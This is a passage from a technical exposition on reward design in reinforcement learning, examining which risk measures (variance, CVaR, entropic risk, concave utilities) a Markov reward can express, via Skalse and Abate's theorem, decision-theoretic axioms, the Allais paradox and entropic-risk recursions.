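Then there are constants a and b, with b > 0, such that G₁(ξ) = b·G₂(ξ) + a for every trajectory ξ, so each return is an affine transformation of the other. Taking expectations gives E[G₁] = b·E[G₂] + a, so the two rewards also rank all policies alike in every environment.

Applying an increasing function f to the return G leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged. If some Markov reward had f(G) as its return, the theorem would apply to it, and f would have to be a straight line over all the returns that occur, so maximizing the expected value of f(G) would be risk-neutral.

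The proof again uses the discounted frequencies, but for a single trajectory. Their sum weighted by the rewards is the return. The frequencies are never negative and total 1/(1 − γ), so together they give a point in a simplex, a generalised triangle or tetrahedron with one corner for each state-action pair. A trajectory that repeats one pair for ever gives that pair's corner, and one that uses only two pairs gives a point on the edge between their corners.

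The main step is to show that such trajectories cover the whole edge. We call the two pairs low and high. For any target α between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), this requires a set of time steps whose discounts γᵗ add up to α. The trajectory then uses the high pair at those time steps and the low pair at the others.

We can find the steps by going through them in order and taking each γᵗ that fits into what remains of α. This works as long as the remainder never exceeds the sum of the discounts still to come. This condition holds at the start because α is at most 1/(1 − γ), the sum of all the discounts. If γᵗ fits, taking it reduces the remainder and the available sum by the same amount. If it does not fit, the remainder is less than γᵗ, and the later discounts sum to γᵗ × γ/(1 − γ), which is at least γᵗ exactly when γ ≥ 0.5. The available sum shrinks towards zero, so the remainder does too.

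Skalse and Abate find the steps by writing α in base 1/γ, much as one writes a number in binary. Their version has a small gap, because the usual expansion of a large α begins with a power of 1/γ greater than 1, but no step has a discount greater than 1. The gap closes if one starts at step 0 and takes each discount that keeps the total at or below α.

The last step of the proof is geometric. The points where R₁ gives a particular return form a plane, and the plane through the centre of the simplex crosses the edges at enough points to determine it. Trajectories exist at all of those points and have equal return under R₁, so they must also have equal return under R₂. The two rewards therefore have the same planes of equal return, which makes one return an affine function of the other.

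Suppose γ = 0.5 and R₁ gives three state-action pairs rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1. Repeating the middle pair forever returns 0.4/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A trajectory that repeats the rewards 0, 1, 1, 0 forever also returns 0.8, because its first four steps contribute 0.75 and each later block of four contributes a sixteenth of the one before. The two trajectories have equal returns under R₁, so they must also have equal returns under R₂. This means R₂ must set the middle pair's reward 40% of the way from the low pair's reward to the high pair's. If those are 0 and 1, for example, the middle reward must be 0.4. Once the low and high rewards are chosen, the same argument fixes the reward of every other pair.

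### A shorter argument for smooth utilities

For a smooth f, a little calculus is enough. Let r be the first reward and x the return from the next step onwards, so that G = r + γx. If a Markov reward has the returns f(G) and pays r′ at the first step, then

f(r + γx) = r′ + γf(x)

for every return x that can follow. Differentiating with respect to x and dividing by γ gives f′(r + γx) = f′(x), so f has the same slope at x and at r + γx. Applying this repeatedly takes x to r + γr + γ²x and so on, and these points approach r/(1 − γ), the return from receiving r for ever. If the slope is continuous, f has the same slope at every x as it has at r/(1 − γ), and so f is a straight line.

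This argument holds even if f is not increasing. The possible returns must fill an interval so that we can differentiate with respect to the return, and they always do when γ ≥ 0.5.

The equation also shows why exponential utility fails. With f(x) = −exp(−βx), the left side is −exp(−βr) × exp(−βγx). The first reward enters as a factor that multiplies the term for later rewards, but a Markov reward can only be added to that term. A discount that varies with the transition can help because it can supply this factor. The exponential also leaves γ inside the exponent.

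### The standard utility functions

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four common utilities. If γ is at least 0.5 and the original reward is not trivial, no Markov reward has returns equal to any of the following, where α > 0:

- exponential utility, −exp(−αG)
- power utility, (G^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α), for α other than 1
- logarithmic utility, ln G
- quadratic utility, G − αG², provided no return exceeds 1/(2α), the point at which this function starts to fall

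The published version of Skalse and Abate's paper omits the minus sign inside the exponential. It defines exponential utility as −exp(αc) with α > 0, which falls as the outcome c improves, so an agent maximising it would seek low returns. Their impossibility result is unaffected because they state it for every non-zero α, which includes the correct sign.

*The Reward Hypothesis is False* makes the same argument about risk-averse tasks and two other classes of task, and concludes that this disproves Sutton's hypothesis. But its proofs concern scalar Markov rewards, so they refute only the Markov version of the hypothesis. Sutton mentions only "a received scalar signal" and does not require the signal to depend on the current state and action alone.

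### Low discount factors

The condition γ ≥ 0.5 ensures that, with rewards of 0 and 1 only, the possible returns fill the whole interval from 0 to 1/(1 − γ). For smaller γ, there are gaps. A trajectory that starts with reward 0 returns at most γ/(1 − γ), and one that starts with reward 1 returns at least 1, so when γ is 0.2, no trajectory returns anything between 0.25 and 1. Smaller copies of this gap appear at every later step. Only the values of f at possible returns matter, so gaps can allow an f that is not a straight line.

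Skalse and Abate write that it is unclear whether their condition is strictly necessary, but some condition of this kind is. Let γ = 0.2, and let R₁ give three state-action pairs rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1, while R₂ gives them 0, 0.6 and 1. Under either reward, any two of the pairs differ by at least 0.4, and all later steps together can offset at most 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 0.25 of that difference. The first step at which two trajectories differ therefore decides which has the higher return. Since both rewards order the pairs the same way, they also rank all trajectories the same way. But repeating each pair forever gives returns of 0, 0.5 and 1.25 under R₁, and 0, 0.75 and 1.25 under R₂, and no affine function maps the first list to the second.

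These two rewards also lead to different choices under risk. Suppose the agent can either take the middle pair for certain or accept a gamble that gives the low or the high pair with equal chance, and that later rewards are the same either way. The gamble is worth 0.5 under both rewards. The middle pair is worth 0.4 under R₁, so an agent with R₁ gambles, but it is worth 0.6 under R₂, so an agent with R₂ takes the middle pair. With a low enough discount factor, a designer can therefore make an agent somewhat more cautious without changing how it ranks certain outcomes. The designer still cannot build in a general concave utility, because the coin-toss argument holds for every γ.

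The exact threshold is 1/3. Below it, the later steps can offset less than half of the difference between the lowest and highest rewards. Two middle rewards, one just below 0.5 and one just above it, then give another counterexample of the same kind.

The theorem holds when γ is at least 1/3. Suppose R₁ is scaled so that the low pair gives 0, the high pair gives 1 and a middle pair gives x, at most 0.5. One trajectory begins with the middle pair and a second begins with the low pair, and both use only the low and high pairs afterwards. At each later step t, the second trajectory's discounted reward can be γᵗ more than the first's, γᵗ less or the same. Because γ is at least 1/3, these differences can add up to any amount from 0 to γ/(1 − γ), which is at least 0.5. Some choice of later steps therefore ties the two trajectories, and the tie fixes x for R₂ as well. With γ = 0.4 and x = 0.4, for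 example, the rewards 0.4, 0, 0, … tie with 0, 1, 0, 0, … If x is above 0.5, the same argument works with a second trajectory that begins with the high pair.

None of this affects ordinary practice, where discount factors are much higher.

### Environments shaped like trees

In any environment, most sequences of state-action pairs are impossible. If a reward only has to be right for the possible ones, the theorem's conclusion can fail. Skalse and Abate give the example of a tree where only one path leads to each state and the rewards stop once the agent reaches a leaf. There, a Markov reward can have returns equal to any function f of the original return G. The last state before the leaf identifies the whole path, so the designer can set the reward there to f(G) divided by the discount for that step, and every earlier reward to 0.

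The courier's problem works this way because each run contains a single payment and the state at that moment identifies it. With f(x) = 1 − exp(−x), the designer replaces the payment of 2 for arriving on time with 1.264 and the payment of 4 for arriving early with 1.729. After discounting by 0.5, the main road has an expected return of 0.632 and the shortcut has half of 0.865, or 0.432. These are the expected utilities of the original returns.

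Skalse and Abate reply that such a reward is tied too closely to one environment, so they think it more relevant to consider all trajectories. If the courier made a second delivery on the same roads, a robot arriving early might already have earned 0, 1 or 2 on the first trip, and no single reward for arriving early would suit all three cases. The tree also grows quickly. With 20 successive choices between two actions, it has more than a million leaves, and designers use Markov decision processes largely because paths that lead to the same situation can share a state.

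The reply concerns which rewards are useful, so it does not settle what is possible in one fixed environment whose paths merge. The coin toss is such an environment, since heads and tails both lead to C. No Markov reward can express a strictly concave utility there, even if the designer knows everything about the environment.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem is about rankings of single trajectories, so it does not by itself cover variance or CVaR, which depend on how the return varies between runs. A single trajectory has zero variance, and its CVaR is its return.

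The corollary on quadratic utility may look like a result about variance, but expanding the expectation shows the difference:

E[G − αG²] = E[G] − αVar[G] − α(E[G])²

The variance-penalised mean does not include the last term. This term does not affect the comparison between two policies with the same mean, but it lowers the score of a policy with a high mean, even if its return is certain.

The theorem can be connected to these measures through an environment with a single state and several actions, where every sequence of actions is possible. An agent that follows a fixed sequence gets a deterministic return, and the variance-penalised mean, CVaR and the entropic value all rank deterministic returns by size. A Markov reward that reproduces any of these measures must therefore rank trajectories as the original reward does. By the theorem, its returns are then an affine transformation of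 the original ones, so it ranks all policies by their mean original return, regardless of risk.

For example, let γ = 0.5 and let the two actions give rewards of 0 and 1. One policy chooses its first action by tossing a coin and then always takes the action with reward 0. Another takes the action with reward 1 at the second step only. Both have a mean return of 0.5, so such a reward gives them the same value, although their CVaRs at 50% are 0 and 0.5 respectively. The argument applies only if the agent can keep track of time, and so follow a fixed sequence of actions, which excludes stationary policies.

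### Utility inside and outside the expectation

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying an objective, including Markov rewards, temporal logic formulas and combinations of several rewards. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they prove whether the first can express every ordering of stationary policies that the second can, in all environments. Two of the 17 apply a function f to the return G. E[f(G)] applies f to the return of each run and then averages the results, while f(E[G]) applies f to the average return. The designer can choose the reward, the discount factor and f, which can be any function.

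E[f(G)] can express everything a Markov reward can, since f may leave the return unchanged. It can also express orderings of policies with a sudden jump. In one of Subramani and colleagues' examples, an agent can stay where it is or leave for good, and the designer wants it never to leave. Any policy with a fixed nonzero chance of leaving at each step will leave eventually, so the designer considers all of these policies equally bad.

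The expected return under a Markov reward changes continuously with the chance of leaving. If all policies that might leave have the same expected return, the policy that never leaves must have it too, because it is their limit as that chance falls to zero. E[f(G)] can give the policy that never leaves a different score. Suppose the agent receives 1 each time it stays and 0 after leaving, and let f be 1 when the return is the highest possible and 0 otherwise. Then the policy that never leaves scores 1, and every other policy scores 0.

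If f can be any function, E[f(G)] is as expressive as an arbitrary function of the trajectory. Subramani and colleagues prove this by choosing rewards and a low discount factor so that no two trajectories have the same return. With nine kinds of transition, for instance, the designer could use rewards from 0 to 8 and γ = 0.1. A trajectory with rewards 3, 0, 7, … would have a return of 3.07…, and its digits would identify every transition in order. The function f can then map each return to whatever value the designer wants for that trajectory.

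Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that this requires infinite precision and a function that may jump arbitrarily, and they suggest repeating the comparison with continuous or monotonic functions. The result has little to do with risk aversion, where the designer starts with a meaningful reward and discount factor and applies a smooth concave function to the return.

The other form, f(E[G]), covers the earlier threshold objective, which is met once some action has a probability of at least 0.5. Neither a Markov reward nor E[f(G)] can express this objective, because the expected value of any function of the trajectory that encourages the action keeps rising as the action becomes more probable, even above 0.5.

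But f(E[G]) cannot express risk aversion. It averages the return before applying f, so policies with the same mean return always tie. With f(x) = 1 − exp(−x), the courier's main road and shortcut both score 0.632 under f(E[G]), whereas the shortcut drops to 0.432 under E[f(G)]. Changing the reward does not fix this in general, because the three policies after the coin toss tie under any reward.

CVaR and the variance-penalised mean belong to a broader class in the comparison by Subramani and colleagues, the functions of the whole probability distribution over trajectories, which include both E[f(G)] and f(E[G]). They prove that, for stationary policies, this class is exactly as expressive as functions of the occupancy measure, or as functions of the expected returns of several Markov rewards. The proof for several rewards uses a separate reward for each possible transition, which would be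 impractical in a large environment. They suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive formalisms efficiently in general, but their comparison does not measure how hard each one is to optimise.

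## Which axioms of rational preference each risk measure breaks

In the proofs so far, we started with an objective and looked for a reward to match it. Decision theorists usually start with a preference. They list axioms, conditions they think a rational preference should satisfy, and then prove what kind of score can represent a preference that satisfies them. Variance and CVaR violate at least one of these axioms even when the agent makes only one choice, while the entropic value does so only when rewards arrive one after another.

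### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty in the 1940s. Bowling and colleagues apply them to histories, the finite sequences of observations and actions that an agent can experience. Each option is a probability distribution over histories, and the option pA + (1 − p)B gives A with probability p and B otherwise. A ≿ B means that A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means that they tie. There are four axioms:

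- Completeness: for any A and B, A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Independence: for any A, B and C and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C.
- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, then some mixture of A and C ties with B.

Independence is the axiom that matters most for risk. Bowling and colleagues explain it with a choice of snacks. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. This should hold for any chance of heads, as long as it is the same for both coins.

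Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies all four axioms exactly when some utility function u ranks the options by their expected utility. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives the usual construction of u. Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel on time, deliver it late or crash, in that order of preference. The best outcome is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, a late delivery is as good as some mixture of the other two, say an 80% chance of being on time and a 20% chance of a crash, so its utility is 0.8. By independence, this mixture can replace a late delivery inside any larger gamble without making the gamble better or worse. An even chance of a late delivery or a crash therefore has an expected utility of 0.4 and is as good as a 40% chance of being on time and a 60% chance of a crash.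 Every gamble reduces in this way to a probability of the best outcome.

These four axioms are enough to construct a reward. When transition t follows history h, the designer can set the reward to the change in utility, u(h followed by t) − u(h), and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. Such a reward may depend on everything that has happened, so it is generally not Markov. A preference that breaks one of the four axioms cannot be expressed as expected reward even when the reward may depend on the whole history.

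### Temporal γ-indifference and the Markov Reward Theorem

A Markov reward assigns each transition (one observation and one action) a value that does not depend on the rest of the history. This requires a fifth axiom, about how strongly the agent prefers one option to another.

Bowling and colleagues express strength of preference without numbers, by using mixtures between which the agent is indifferent. If the agent prefers A to B by as much as it prefers C to D, then u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D). Rearranging gives u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), so the agent is indifferent between an even mixture of A and D and an even mixture of B and C. Uneven mixtures can express that one preference is, say, half as strong as another.

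Write t·A for the option in which transition t happens first and A follows. Temporal γ-indifference requires, for every A, B and t,

[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on t. In terms of utility, this says that u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)], so putting t first multiplies the strength of the preference between A and B by γ(t). When γ(t) is 1, the axiom describes an agent that faces two histories with equal probability and does not mind which of them t precedes, even if it likes one history far more than the other. The agent experiences t half the time in either case.

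The Markov Reward Theorem states that a preference satisfies all five axioms exactly when there are a reward r and a discount γ, both functions of the transition alone, such that expected utility represents the preference and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every transition t and history h, with a utility of 0 for the empty history. The first four axioms supply u, and adding a constant to it sets the utility of the empty history to 0. Now define r(t) as the utility of the history that consists of t alone, and apply the fifth axiom with h as A and the empty history as B. Since u is linear in probabilities, the tie becomes an equation between weighted sums. Multiplying it by 1 + γ(t) leaves u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), which is the recursion.

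Conversely, if the recursion holds, then u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) for every history h. Any two histories h₁ and h₂ therefore satisfy u(t·h₁) − γ(t)u(h₁) = u(t·h₂) − γ(t)u(h₂). Rearranging so that both sides are sums and dividing by 1 + γ(t) gives the indifference that the axiom requires.

The reward is unique up to multiplication by a positive number. Adding the same constant to every reward is not allowed, because it would favour longer histories over shorter ones. The discount may differ between transitions, so a designer who must use a fixed discount factor needs the fifth axiom to hold with the same γ for every t.

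The axioms apply to all probability distributions over histories, but any one environment produces only some of them. A preference that breaks an axiom can therefore still agree with a Markov reward in a particular environment, as all three risk measures do in the courier's problem.

### Related axioms and results

These axioms give no reason to prefer a fixed discount. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) illustrates this with an agent that walks forever along a cliff on one of three parallel paths. The agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Staying on the high path has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100, and Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes that change paths. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the best routes imply utilities of −30 for the high path and −20 for the middle path, which reverses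 their order. No other fixed γ works either.

These utilities nevertheless satisfy all seven of Pitis's axioms. The first four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in a slightly different form, applied to pairs of a starting state and a policy. The fifth makes the agent indifferent between policies that differ only in situations it will never meet. The sixth, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank the plans that could follow an action the same way before and after taking that action. These six imply a recursion like the one above, with a discount that depends on the state and action. The seventh requires the distant future to matter less and less, but individual discounts may still be above 1.

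Earlier economists ruled out discount factors above 1 because repeating such a transition forever could make utility grow without limit. Pitis replies that an agent need not have preferences about impossible sequences, such as a chess game in which White plays the pawn move e4 every turn. Bowling and colleagues still require discount factors to be at most 1, which matters for entropic risk.

Pitis also shows how much a fixed discount can still do. Let U*(s,a) be the utility of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and U*(s′) the utility of acting optimally from the next state s′. For any γ below 1, the Markov reward

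R(s,a) = U*(s,a) − γE[U*(s′)]

makes the same policy optimal and gives it the correct value. This reward carries more information than the trivial one, because it also gives the right value to a single wrong action followed by optimal behaviour. But it can still reverse the order of policies that go wrong repeatedly, and the designer has to know U* before writing it down.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace Pitis's extra axioms with a single axiom, memorylessness, which says that A ≿ B exactly when t·A ≿ t·B. In other words, a transition that has certainly happened should not affect how the agent ranks what comes next. Together with the first four axioms, memorylessness implies that every transition has a reward and a positive multiplier on all later utility. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the first four axioms, temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) is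 allowed to exceed 1.

To get an ordinary sum of rewards, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity. If two options both begin with the same trajectory with probability p, and may otherwise lead to different things, then replacing that trajectory with another in both options must not change which option is better. This forces the multiplier m(t) to be 1. An even chance of some history h or the empty history ties with itself. By additivity, if we put t before h on one side and before the empty history on the other, the two sides still tie. In terms of utility, r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h), so m(t) = 1 whenever u(h) is not zero.

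Abel and colleagues define a task in a given environment as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. For each kind, they find tasks that no Markov reward can express. In a variant of their two-state example described earlier, the agent must take a different action in each state, and again no Markov reward makes only the acceptable policies optimal. Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to temporal γ-indifference. The agent should prefer action 2 in the second state after taking action 1 in the first, and action 1 after taking action 2. The axiom allows the first step only to multiply the later preference by a number between 0 and 1, which can weaken the preference but not reverse it.

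Abel and colleagues also give a method for testing whether a Markov reward can express a particular task. It first computes how often each policy visits each state. It then treats the rewards as unknowns and turns the task into linear conditions on them, such as "policy 1 scores more than policy 2". Linear programming either finds suitable rewards or shows that there are none. A designer could rank the deterministic policies of a small environment by CVaR and test the ranking this way. The ranking can be very long, though, since 20 states with three actions each allow about 3.5 billion deterministic policies.

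Abel and colleagues ran the test on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. The proportion that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These sets were arbitrary, so the proportions are weak evidence of how often a risk measure would fail.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes this line of work in terms from linguistics. Rewards are the syntax of a goal, and the preferences they represent are its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing until someone specifies how rewards combine and how the total ranks policies. Two different rewards can also have the same meaning, as an active and a passive sentence can. In their informal summary of the 2021 theorem, Abel and Ho state that every finite environment has a set of acceptable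 policies that no Markov reward can express. This is too strong, because with one state and two actions, for example, a Markov reward can express every such set.

Abel and Ho list risk-sensitive goals among those that can express more than Markov reward and still allow dynamic programming, which finds a good policy by working backwards from later decisions to earlier ones. For these goals they cite a 1972 paper by Ronald Howard and James Matheson on exponential utility. The entry is right for the entropic value, but it should not be read as covering variance, which Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved is NP-hard to minimise.

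### Testing the measures on a single choice

Let A be a guaranteed return of 1, and let B and C both be a guaranteed return of 0. An even mixture of A and C gives 1 or 0 with equal probability, while an even mixture of B and C always gives 0. Independence requires the preference between A and B to stay the same when each is mixed with C.

| | A | B | ½A + ½C | ½B + ½C | Effect of mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
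| Variance (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | A tie becomes a strict preference |
| Variance-penalised mean, λ = 4 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | The ranking reverses |
| CVaR at 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A strict preference becomes a tie |
| Entropic value, β = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.380 | 0 | The ranking stays the same |

The variance-penalised mean still breaks independence when λ is smaller. If A returns x instead of 1, the even mixture has a mean of x/2 and a variance of x²/4, so its score is below 0 whenever λx is above 2. With λ = 0.5, any x above 4 reverses the ranking.

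In general, the variance-penalised mean of pA + (1 − p)B is the weighted average of A's and B's scores minus λp(1 − p) times the squared difference between their means. If A and B tie but have different means, every mixture of them scores below both. The last term is zero when the means are equal, which fits the earlier finding that variance is easier to express among policies with the same mean.

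CVaR can also reverse a ranking, for the same reason that no Markov reward could express its ranking of the four deterministic policies. At the 50% level, CVaR ranks a certain return of 0.4 above an even chance of 0 or 2. Mixing each equally with a certain return of 10 reverses the ranking, because the first mixture scores 0.4 and the second scores 1.

Violating one axiom is enough to rule out expected utility, so no function of the history has an expectation that ranks options the way variance, the variance-penalised mean or CVaR does. This rules out history-dependent rewards too, because their expected total is also an expected utility.

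The entropic value ranks options in the same order as E[−exp(−βG)], which is an expected utility. It therefore satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including independence for every mixture.

The next table shows which of the axioms each measure satisfies and which it breaks. The original return is assumed here to be an undiscounted sum, which keeps the effect of time separate from the effect of discounting.

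| | Completeness and transitivity | Continuity | Independence | Memorylessness | Temporal γ-indifference with one fixed γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Variance | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Variance-penalised mean | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| CVaR | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Entropic value | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The first column is the same throughout because any numerical score gives a complete and transitive ranking. Continuity holds because each score changes gradually as the proportions of a mixture change. Some risk measures break continuity. The median return, for example, jumps from 0 to 1 as the chance of getting 1 rather than 0 passes one half, so no mixture of the two ranks equal to a guaranteed 0.5.

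Without discounting, all the measures satisfy memorylessness. A guaranteed payment at the start adds the same amount to every outcome, which leaves variance unchanged and raises every other score by that amount. With discounting, variance and CVaR still satisfy the axiom, but the variance-penalised mean and the entropic value do not. Discounting shrinks later gambles, and these two measures penalise small gambles proportionally less than large ones.

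The variance-penalised mean and CVaR violate temporal γ-indifference even if γ may vary between transitions, because the same transition would need different values of γ for different comparisons. For a transition that pays 1, CVaR at 50% would need a γ of 1/3 to compare a certain 1 with a certain 0, but 1/2 to compare a certain 2 with a certain 0. For the same transition, the variance-penalised mean with λ = 4 would need a γ of about 0.06 to compare a certain 1 with a certain 0, but 1 to compare a certain 1 with an even chance of 0 or 2. These violations are unsurprising, since both measures break independence and temporal γ-indifference is itself a statement about mixtures.

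The entropic value fails for a different reason. Suppose β = 1 and the agent must choose between adding 1 to the return if a fair coin lands heads and adding 0.5 if it lands tails. With no other reward, the first choice is better, with an entropic value of 0.380 against 0.219. But if heads already brings a reward of 1, the second choice is better, by 0.719 to 0.566, because the entropic value gives more weight to an increase where the return is lower. Under a Markov reward with a fixed discount, the existing reward adds the same amount to the value of both choices, so it cannot change which is better.

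### Which axiom fails in the coin toss

Bowling and colleagues discuss risk through an example like the earlier coin toss. When λ is large enough, the best policy is to pick the opposite of the coin, but no Markov reward can single out that policy. With λ = 4, it has a variance-penalised mean of 1. An agent that cannot remember the coin can only pick 1 with some fixed probability q, which gives a variance-penalised mean of 4q² − 3q − 0.5. The highest value is 0.5, at q = 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure of Markov rewards here to a violation of temporal γ-indifference, and say that the designer can overcome it by adding information to the state.

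Independence fails in this example too. Let A be heads followed by picking 1, which returns 2, and let B be heads followed by picking 0, which returns 1. Alone, A is better than B. Let C be tails followed by picking 1, which returns 1. Mixing A equally with C gives the policy that always picks 1, which scores 0.5, while mixing B equally with C gives the policy that picks 0 on heads and 1 on tails, which scores 1. This is the same reversal as in the first table, with every return higher by 1.

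An agent that knew in advance that the coin would land heads would take the extra 1. It gives up the payment only because the coin could have landed tails. Bowling and colleagues connect independence with risk aversion when they introduce that axiom, but they mention only the fifth axiom when discussing this example.

Adding information to the state completely repairs failures over time but only partly repairs failures of independence. The earlier task of taking different actions in two states fails only over time. Its preference satisfies independence because the designer could give a utility of 1 to histories with different actions and 0 to the rest. If the state records the first action, a Markov reward can equal 1 whenever the second action differs from it. The expected reward is then the probability of completing the task (up to a constant factor from discounting), so it orders all policies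 correctly.

A preference that breaks independence has no such utility function. After the coin toss, recording the coin in the state lets a reward make the best policy optimal, but recording past events does not, in general, let a reward reproduce the ordering of policies. For example, suppose an agent picks 1 or 0 once, and then the run ends. It has collected nothing before it chooses, so recording the reward so far adds no information. With λ = 4, always picking 0 scores 0, always picking 1 scores 1, and picking at random scores −0.5. The expected reward for picking at random is always halfway between the other two, so no reward can rank it below both. CVaR at 50% scores the same three policies 0, 1 and 0, and no reward can match that ordering either.

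### Does independence bind a rational agent?

If rationality does not require independence, these failures may count against expected reward more than against the risk measures. Pitis declines to argue for the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, saying only that theorists have debated them for years. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that independence once made people sceptical of the whole theory, but they think examples like the apple and the banana show the axiom's appeal.

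Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend the independence axiom with a coin that has already landed but is still covered. The agent chooses L or M and gets its choice if the coin shows tails, but if it shows heads, the agent gets the same thing either way. The choice matters only on tails, so an agent that prefers L to M should choose L without waiting to see the coin. Other arguments concern how an agent that breaks the axiom fares as its plan unfolds, and they belong with the question of why the best plan changes over time.

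The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known objection in 1953. In a common version, the first choice is between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise in either case. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

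No expected utility function allows this combination of preferences. Both options in the first choice include an 89% chance of $1 million. Replacing it with an 89% chance of nothing in both options gives the second choice, so by independence the preference should stay the same. Allais thought that certainty has a value of its own and that a reasonable person may judge a gamble as a whole rather than one outcome at a time, so he did not consider these people confused.

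Defenders of independence often reply that any extra disappointment should count as part of the outcome, so getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than getting nothing when that was likely all along. Critics answer that if theorists can redescribe outcomes this freely, the axiom no longer rules anything out. Bowling and colleagues instead argue, when discussing studies of human behaviour, that people can have rational goals and still pursue them irrationally. That would explain hasty mistakes, but it is less convincing for someone who has heard the argument for independence and still stands by both choices.

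Even if Allais was right, his examples do not support every risk measure that breaks the axiom. The table gives the scores for his two choices, in millions of dollars.

| | First choice: certain 1 | First choice: gamble | Second choice: 11% chance of 1 | Second choice: 10% chance of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-penalised mean, λ = 0.2 | 1 | 1.098 | 0.090 | 0.050 |
| CVaR at 50% | 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
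| Entropic value, β = 1 | 1 | 1.084 | 0.072 | 0.105 |

With λ = 0.2, the variance-penalised mean favours the gamble in the first choice and the safer option in the second, the opposite of the pattern Allais defended. No λ produces his pattern, because favouring the safer option in the first choice requires λ above about 0.27, while favouring the gamble in the second requires λ below about 0.18.

More seriously, the variance-penalised mean can favour an option that never turns out better than the alternative. With λ = 4, it scores a certain return of 0 above an even chance of 0 or 1. Most theorists who reject independence still object to such preferences, so they would have little reason to defend this measure.

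CVaR is easier to defend. Improving one of an option's outcomes never lowers its score, although it may not raise it. At 50%, CVaR favours the certain million in the first choice and is indifferent in the second, so it allows the popular pair of choices without requiring it. It also belongs to a family of theories, which economists developed partly in response to Allais, that weight each outcome according to its rank among the possible outcomes. CVaR at 50% doubles the weight of the worst half and ignores the rest. There can also be practical reasons to use CVaR, whether or not rationality requires independence. For example, a bank has to care about CVaR if its regulator uses it to set the bank's capital requirement.

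## Entropic risk, which fails only under a fixed discount

The entropic value satisfies independence, so it can be represented by an expected utility. The only remaining obstacle to expressing it as a Markov reward is the way rewards accumulate over time. Letting the discount depend on the transition removes this obstacle if the original return is undiscounted, but not if it is discounted.

### Removing the logarithm

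The entropic value ranks policies as the expectation of −exp(−βG) does, because the logarithm does not affect the order. An equivalent utility with a more convenient scale is

u(G) = (1 − exp(−βG))/β

On this scale, a return of 0 has a utility of 0, and u(G) approaches G as β approaches 0. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) uses the same function.

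### The recursion for undiscounted totals

Howard and Matheson showed in 1972 how to maximise this utility by working backwards. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives r(s,a), moves to s′ and collects a further total of G′, with no discounting. Then

E[exp(−β(r(s,a) + G′))] = exp(−βr(s,a)) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) E[exp(−βG′) | s′]

The agent wants this quantity to be as small as possible. All the factors are positive, so it should minimise the expectation separately for each s′. If V(s′) is the highest entropic value it can get from s′, the minimum is exp(−βV(s′)). Taking the logarithm and dividing by −β gives

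V(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) − (1/β) ln Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) exp(−βV(s′)) }

*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) gives the recursion for problems with a fixed number of steps. It also covers random rewards, replacing r(s,a) with the reward's entropic value.

In the coin toss, for example, always picking 1 gives a total of 2 after heads and 1 after tails. With β = 1, this policy's entropic value at the start is −ln[½exp(−2) + ½exp(−1)], or 1.380.

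The recursion does not involve the reward collected so far, which only multiplies exp(−βG) by a positive factor.

### A discount that depends on the reward

The same property turns the utility into a sum of rewards. If the agent first receives r and then a total of x, its utility is

u(r + x) = (1 − exp(−βr)exp(−βx))/β = (1 − exp(−βr))/β + exp(−βr)u(x)

The designer can therefore set

r′ = (1 − exp(−βr))/β and γ′ = exp(−βr)

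so that u(r + x) = r′ + γ′u(x). This is exactly the recursion in the Markov Reward Theorem. For β = 1 and two rewards of 1, r′ is 0.632 and γ′ is 0.368. The total is 0.632 + 0.368 × 0.632 = 0.865, which is 1 − exp(−2).

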